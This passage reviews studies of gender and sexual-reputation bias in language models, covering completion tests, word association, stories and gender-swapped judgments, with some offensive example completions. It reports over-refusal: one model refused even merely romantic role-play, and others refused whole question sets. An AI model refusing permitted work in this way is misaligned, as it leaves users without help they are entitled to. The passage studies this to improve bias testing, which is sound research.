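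### Other languages

In *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, Touileb and Nozza (2022) applied HONEST to nine Danish, Swedish and Norwegian models to see whether models from countries with a reputation for gender equality would produce fewer stereotypes. Prostitution words were more common for women in eight of the nine models, and the ninth produced none for either sex. The gap was large in a Danish model (28.0 for women and 12.8 for men) but small in a Norwegian one (14.0 and 12.8).

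Touileb and Nozza present these figures as percentages of completions, but they fit better as counts per 100 sentences, each with 20 completions. For women, the Danish model's categories add up to 66, while its overall HONEST score is 3.4%. The figures therefore don't show that the Danish model used prostitution words five times as often as English BERT.

Models trained only on news and Wikipedia did no better than those trained on web pages. This suggests that hurtful completions do not come only from pornography and other crude parts of the web. However, news reports also mention prostitution, and the Norwegian model with the small gap was trained only on news and Wikipedia.

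Words for homosexuality were rare, and the Norwegian models produced none. Touileb and Nozza suspect a cultural difference, but the lexicon may also be part of the reason. They found that its Norwegian version contained wrong and ambiguous words and was missing local terms.

The translation problem is easier to judge in Czech, because a native speaker checked all 3,015 entries in the Czech HurtLex for *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2023). Only 74% were correct Czech words. The Czech and Slovak models in the study produced more hurtful completions for men than for women. With translated sentences and K = 20, the Czech scores were 11.8% for men and 9.3% for women. Many of the completions for men concerned violence, death or sickness. The Polish model's scores were almost equal for men and women.

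These overall scores do not contradict the results on prostitution words, since a model can link men with violence and women with sex. In the same study, a multilingual model gave "sex" among its top three endings for sentences about what women like, in Czech, Slovak and Polish. It did the same for sentences about what men enjoy. A test needs both sexes because the results for women alone might have looked like sexualisation.

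### Other groups of people

In *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022), Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues extended their HONEST test to sexual and gender minorities. They tested five English models with words such as "asexual" and "transgender". On average, the most likely completion was in HurtLex 7% of the time. A model trained on tweets reached 11.4%, compared with 3.5% on the original sentences about men and women.

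Part of the increase is built into the lexicon, which counts even the word "homosexual" as hurtful.

The researchers also scored whole sentences with Perspective, an online service that estimates how toxic a text is. It classified 13% of the most likely completions as attacks on someone's identity. The highest rate for any identity was 87% (13 of 15 sentences), for sentences that the larger BERT model completed about a "demisexual" person (someone who feels sexual attraction only after an emotional bond). When the researchers read those 13 sentences, they judged four to be positive or neutral, which leaves nine, or 60%. A classifier can detect insults that a word list misses, but it may also flag a sentence just because it names a group.

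A single list of female words hides differences between groups of women, as the tests based on first names showed. In *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025) therefore added ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation to the HONEST sentences. They covered 270 marginalised groups in Britain, the United States, Germany and 22 Arab countries. Llama 3 completed an English sentence about what a Black woman likes with a description of oral sex. Bloom, another open model, gave much the same completion to a sentence about what a homosexual woman knows how to do.

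Elsafoury and Hartmann write that most completions about sexual orientation or being transgender concerned sex or pornography, and that heterosexual and cisgender people did not get such completions. They describe the same tendency in Llama 3 for Black women, but give only one example and no rate. The example shows that the model could produce such a sentence, but not how much more often it did so for Black women than for white women or Black men. Counting sexual completions for Black women, white women, Black men and white men would measure the difference.

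### Why a low count can mislead

In the same study, GPT-4 had a HONEST score of about 0.5% in English, while Llama 3, Bloom and a third open model scored between 24% and 27%. GPT-4 may have scored lower because it associated these groups less strongly with hurtful words, or because its later training taught it to avoid those words. In that training, people or programs rate possible answers, and the model learns to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. This doesn't necessarily remove the association.

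A model can also score low because its output is irrelevant. Flan-T5, an older Google model, scored only 6% in English, but it sometimes returned random lines of code, which contain few insults.

Chat training alone does not guarantee a low HONEST score. *FAIRBELIEF* (Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, 2024) ran HONEST on 21 English models and found far higher scores for female than for male words. Vicuna, a version of Llama with extra training on conversations, had one of the worst results. Its smallest version averaged 0.257, compared with 0.103 for the Llama model of the same size. The result depends on whether the extra training penalises insults, and Vicuna's did not do so effectively.

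Research on racial bias supports the idea that a model's polite answers can hide an association. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 models before and after training to follow human values. The training reduced agreement with openly racist statements to almost zero, but bias in indirect tests rose. The paper's explanation is that the safety training takes effect only when the model represents a word as being about race. If sexual insults work similarly, a model might avoid "slut" but still use "easy" more readily about a woman, because "easy" is usually harmless.

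*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that the same model could look biased or unbiased depending on the task. Its scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and higher scores mean more stereotyped answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 on one set of questions, so it usually chose the answer that went against the stereotype, but it did much worse on tasks that did not resemble a bias test. Grok 4.1, which rarely refused, averaged more than 0.82 and was about equally biased on every task.

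### Ways of asking a chat model

Researchers have several alternatives to completion tests. Here is how each might apply to sexual reputation, meaning what people think of someone because of their real or supposed sex life:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Are women who sleep around worse than men who do? | Looks like a test of prejudice |
| Forced choice | Write "Ben" or "Julia" next to each of these words. | A slight preference can look absolute |
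| Story | Write about Julia's holiday romance. | Refusals, and text that is hard to score |
| Matched cases | Judge a complaint about Ben's affairs, then the same one about Julia's. | The name may change more than gender |

Direct questions are the easiest to score but the least informative. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used several methods on the same groups, including lesbians, bisexual people, and men and women in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings from three models released in 2023 and 2024 stayed between 3 and 4, while people's ratings ranged from 2 to 4. The models also refused to apply words like "cold", so the researchers could use only positive words.

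Open questions and creative writing revealed two patterns that a rating scale of positive words could not have detected. When asked for keywords that society associates with bisexual people, both humans and models gave words about confusion. The models' creative texts about bisexual and nonbinary people focused on hardship.

The forced choice comes from the same psychological test as WEAT. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted it for chat models, and found biases in GPT-4 that three standard benchmarks had missed. The model gets a list of words and must write one of two names next to each. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the answers as

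score = (share of the first kind of word given the stereotypical name) + (share of the second kind given the stereotypical name) − 1.

Suppose a list contains ten words about sex and ten about work. If the model writes "Julia" next to eight of the sexual words and "Ben" next to seven of the work words, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A model that writes "Julia" next to every word scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one name does not count as a stereotype.

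A model that assigns "Julia" a 51% probability may write it every time if it always gives its most likely answer. Repeating the test with some randomness in the answers shows how strong the preference is. Testers should also vary the order of the names and, as in an embedding test, separately score words that mean a woman by definition. They should record whether the model could reason before answering. According to the 2026 study, reasoning reduces some of these biases but not others.

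*Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT was asked that question after a word association test, it immediately pointed out the bias in its own answers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked models directly, but in word association most of them paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Word association tests therefore measure something that direct questions do not, though a list of names next to words is far from anything a user would ask for.

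A less artificial test gives the model no list to choose from. Guilbeault and Desikan used data in which people and language models gave their first three associations with a given word. Nobody mentioned gender, yet abstract words drew more male-associated answers and concrete words more female-associated ones. The same procedure could show whether a model associates words like "flirt" and "affair" with women first.

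### Stories

Stories, including sexual ones, are closer to what people use chat models for. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined users' requests for fiction and labelled more than a quarter of them sexually explicit, a share it describes as an underestimate.

Gender differences in the stories models write are well documented. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) summarises an early study of GPT-3, in which the model described female characters mainly by their looks and associated male characters with power. In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They varied the country and the narrator across pairs, had the models write five stories for each combination, and analysed 62,873 stories in all. Stories for sons put more emphasis on ambition and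 action, and stories for daughters on warmth and relationships.

The bedtime-story design would also suit a test of sexualised description. A researcher could ask a model for stories about a new colleague named Julia or Ben, without mentioning looks or romance, then count how often the stories describe the body and record who desires whom and who makes the first move. Word counts alone would not be enough, because Muthukumarana and colleagues found that their word-based measures matched human readers' judgments better for some things than for others.

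Refusals are a bigger problem for sexual stories than for bedtime stories. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, one model declined to write about a fictional person who can always have sex and offered to discuss consent and safe sex instead. If a model refuses more often when the character is a woman, the remaining stories about women will be the tamest, and the test may miss a real difference. Studies should therefore report refusal rates separately for men and women.

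### How chat models handle sexual requests

Chat models differ widely in what they refuse. Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, sent 20 role-play requests to four models in April and May 2025. The requests ranged from romantic conversation at sunset to graphic sex, and she scored the answers from 0 (complete refusal) to 4 (descriptions of sexual activity).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including the merely romantic ones. GPT-4o went along with romantic requests but steered away from explicit sex. Gemini 2.5 Flash went further and consistently refused only the most graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 was unpredictable, and sometimes said it would keep things respectful while describing intimate touching. A program that detects refusals by their opening words would misclassify such answers. For one mildly suggestive request, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek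 both scored 4.

Most of the sample requests ask the model to play a girlfriend named Amy, and Lai reports no comparison with a boyfriend. The study therefore shows which models would write enough text for a test, but not whether they treat men and women differently. Repeating it with "my boyfriend Adam" would be simple. Newer versions of these models may behave differently.

*Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a comparison by gender. It found that Gemini 2.0 accepted requests for sexual content about women more often than ChatGPT-4o, which refused one such request almost every time. The study treats this as a step towards equal treatment, but adds that Gemini also let through more harmful and explicit content. Acceptance rates don't measure how a model portrays the women it writes about.

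Some chat systems do not avoid sex, including companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed users' accounts of the companion Replika and found that in 177 (22.1%), users complained of persistent sexual behaviour they had not asked for. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) recorded 55 instances of stereotyping or erotic content in several such apps, including women in revealing clothes who struggled to lift heavy things. But the researchers had registered as a man looking for women, and a woman looking for men might have seen just as many men in revealing clothes.

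None of these studies measures sexual reputation, and chat-model tests that do are hard to find. The closest templates for such a test are studies that present the same situation with the genders swapped.

### Cases that differ only in gender

In a gender-swapped test, a model judges the same story at least twice, with only the sex of the people changed. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) did this with 1,298 scenarios about bad behaviour in relationships and in public, and found ten models consistently harsher on men. It favours open-ended answers over forced choices because a model can assign both people equal blame but write about one of them more sympathetically.

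In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) rewrote 475 posts from a relationship forum to cover all four combinations of victim and abuser gender. In opposite-sex couples, models recognised abuse less often when the victim was the man.

Two further studies from 2026 are worth a closer look for their designs, although neither measures sexual association. In Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, ten models rated whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered every version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are four of the results:

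| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven of the ten models judged violence against a man more acceptable in at least one comparison. The paper's summary figure of eight in ten also includes a second task, which asked models to imagine who had written a childish sentence, such as one about a doll or an action figure, and to give the writer a name, an age and a gender. Two models attributed boyish sentences to girls more often than the reverse, three did the opposite, and five showed no difference. A tester could easily adapt this task to sexual reputation by describing someone who "slept with half the office", asking for a name and a gender, and counting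 how often the model makes that person a woman.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 distinguished between men and women only when the word was "abuse", which may suggest domestic or sexual violence when the victim is a woman. Changing the victim's sex can therefore change what the act seems to be. "Affair" or "experienced" might also suggest different things about a man and a woman, so a test needs several wordings.

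Llama 4 Scout shows no gender gap because it rejected everything. A chat model that condemns all gossip about people's sex lives would look equally fair, and testing whether it is would require a milder question.

Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of the others. Bolzoni and Capraro left these refusals out of the average. Counting each one as a 1, on the assumption that it expresses strong disagreement, lowers the average for those questions from 4.79 to about 3.6 and widens the gap between men and women from 0.3 to about 1.5. Neither method is clearly right, so it is best to report both.

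### Four versions of 11,270 conflicts

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post described a real conflict between the writer and one other person. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the two people's genders (male or female). Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault.

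Switching one person's sex changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. The other person's sex mattered more than the writer's. A female writer had 9% to 52% lower odds of blame, but a female opponent multiplied the writer's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. In one case, the writer had refused to move near a partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models found no fault when the partner was a man, but blamed the writer when the partner was a woman.

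The odds make the effect sound larger than it is. For example, a rise in probability from 1% to 8% multiplies the odds by more than eight. After subtracting changes in the opposite direction, the net shift towards women was between 1.7% and 5.2% of comparisons. Some verdicts also change when a model answers the same question again. These random changes should go both ways about equally, so the evidence of bias is the direction of the changes rather than their number.

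A design with four versions distinguishes leniency towards a woman from protectiveness towards her, which a design with only two versions would confuse. In tests about sexual reputation, it could distinguish judgments of a woman who has an affair from judgments of someone who has an affair with a woman.

But changing one person's sex in a couple also changes whether the couple is straight or gay. A model that judges a man differently for leaving a boyfriend than for leaving a girlfriend may be reacting to sexual orientation. Comparing all four versions helps separate the two effects, because an effect of orientation should appear in both same-sex couples. Researchers also need to check the rewritten posts. In a sample of 50, GPT-4o's versions expressed the intended sex of the writer 92% of the time.

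### Favourable judgments and sexualised descriptions

Models can judge women more kindly in disputes and still link them with sexual insults, partly because the tests measure different things. A story can describe a woman's body at length and still take her side. In the web embedding from 2014, the words associated with women were likewise more pleasant on average but included clusters of pornographic terms and slurs.

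Sharma and colleagues also draw on research on benevolent sexism, which idealises women and treats them as needing protection. People often rate women as warmer and kinder than men without granting them more authority. If a model has learned this attitude, it may lead the model both to protect a woman in a quarrel and to cast her as the passive partner in a love scene.

This approval is also conditional. The research they cite finds that people reward women for being caring and penalise them for departing from that role. A model's answers might therefore be less sympathetic to a woman with many sexual partners than to women in general. An average over thousands of disputes about rent and families would not reveal this.

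To find out, one could vary sexual behaviour as well as sex. Suppose a model rates four otherwise identical people from 1 to 7 on how much respect they deserve:

| | Few partners | Many partners | Average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.75 | 1.5 |
| Man | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 0.5 |

In these invented figures, the woman has the higher average, and with many partners she rates no lower than the man. But having many partners lowers her respect rating three times as much as his. The difference between the two drops, 1.0, measures the sexual double standard.
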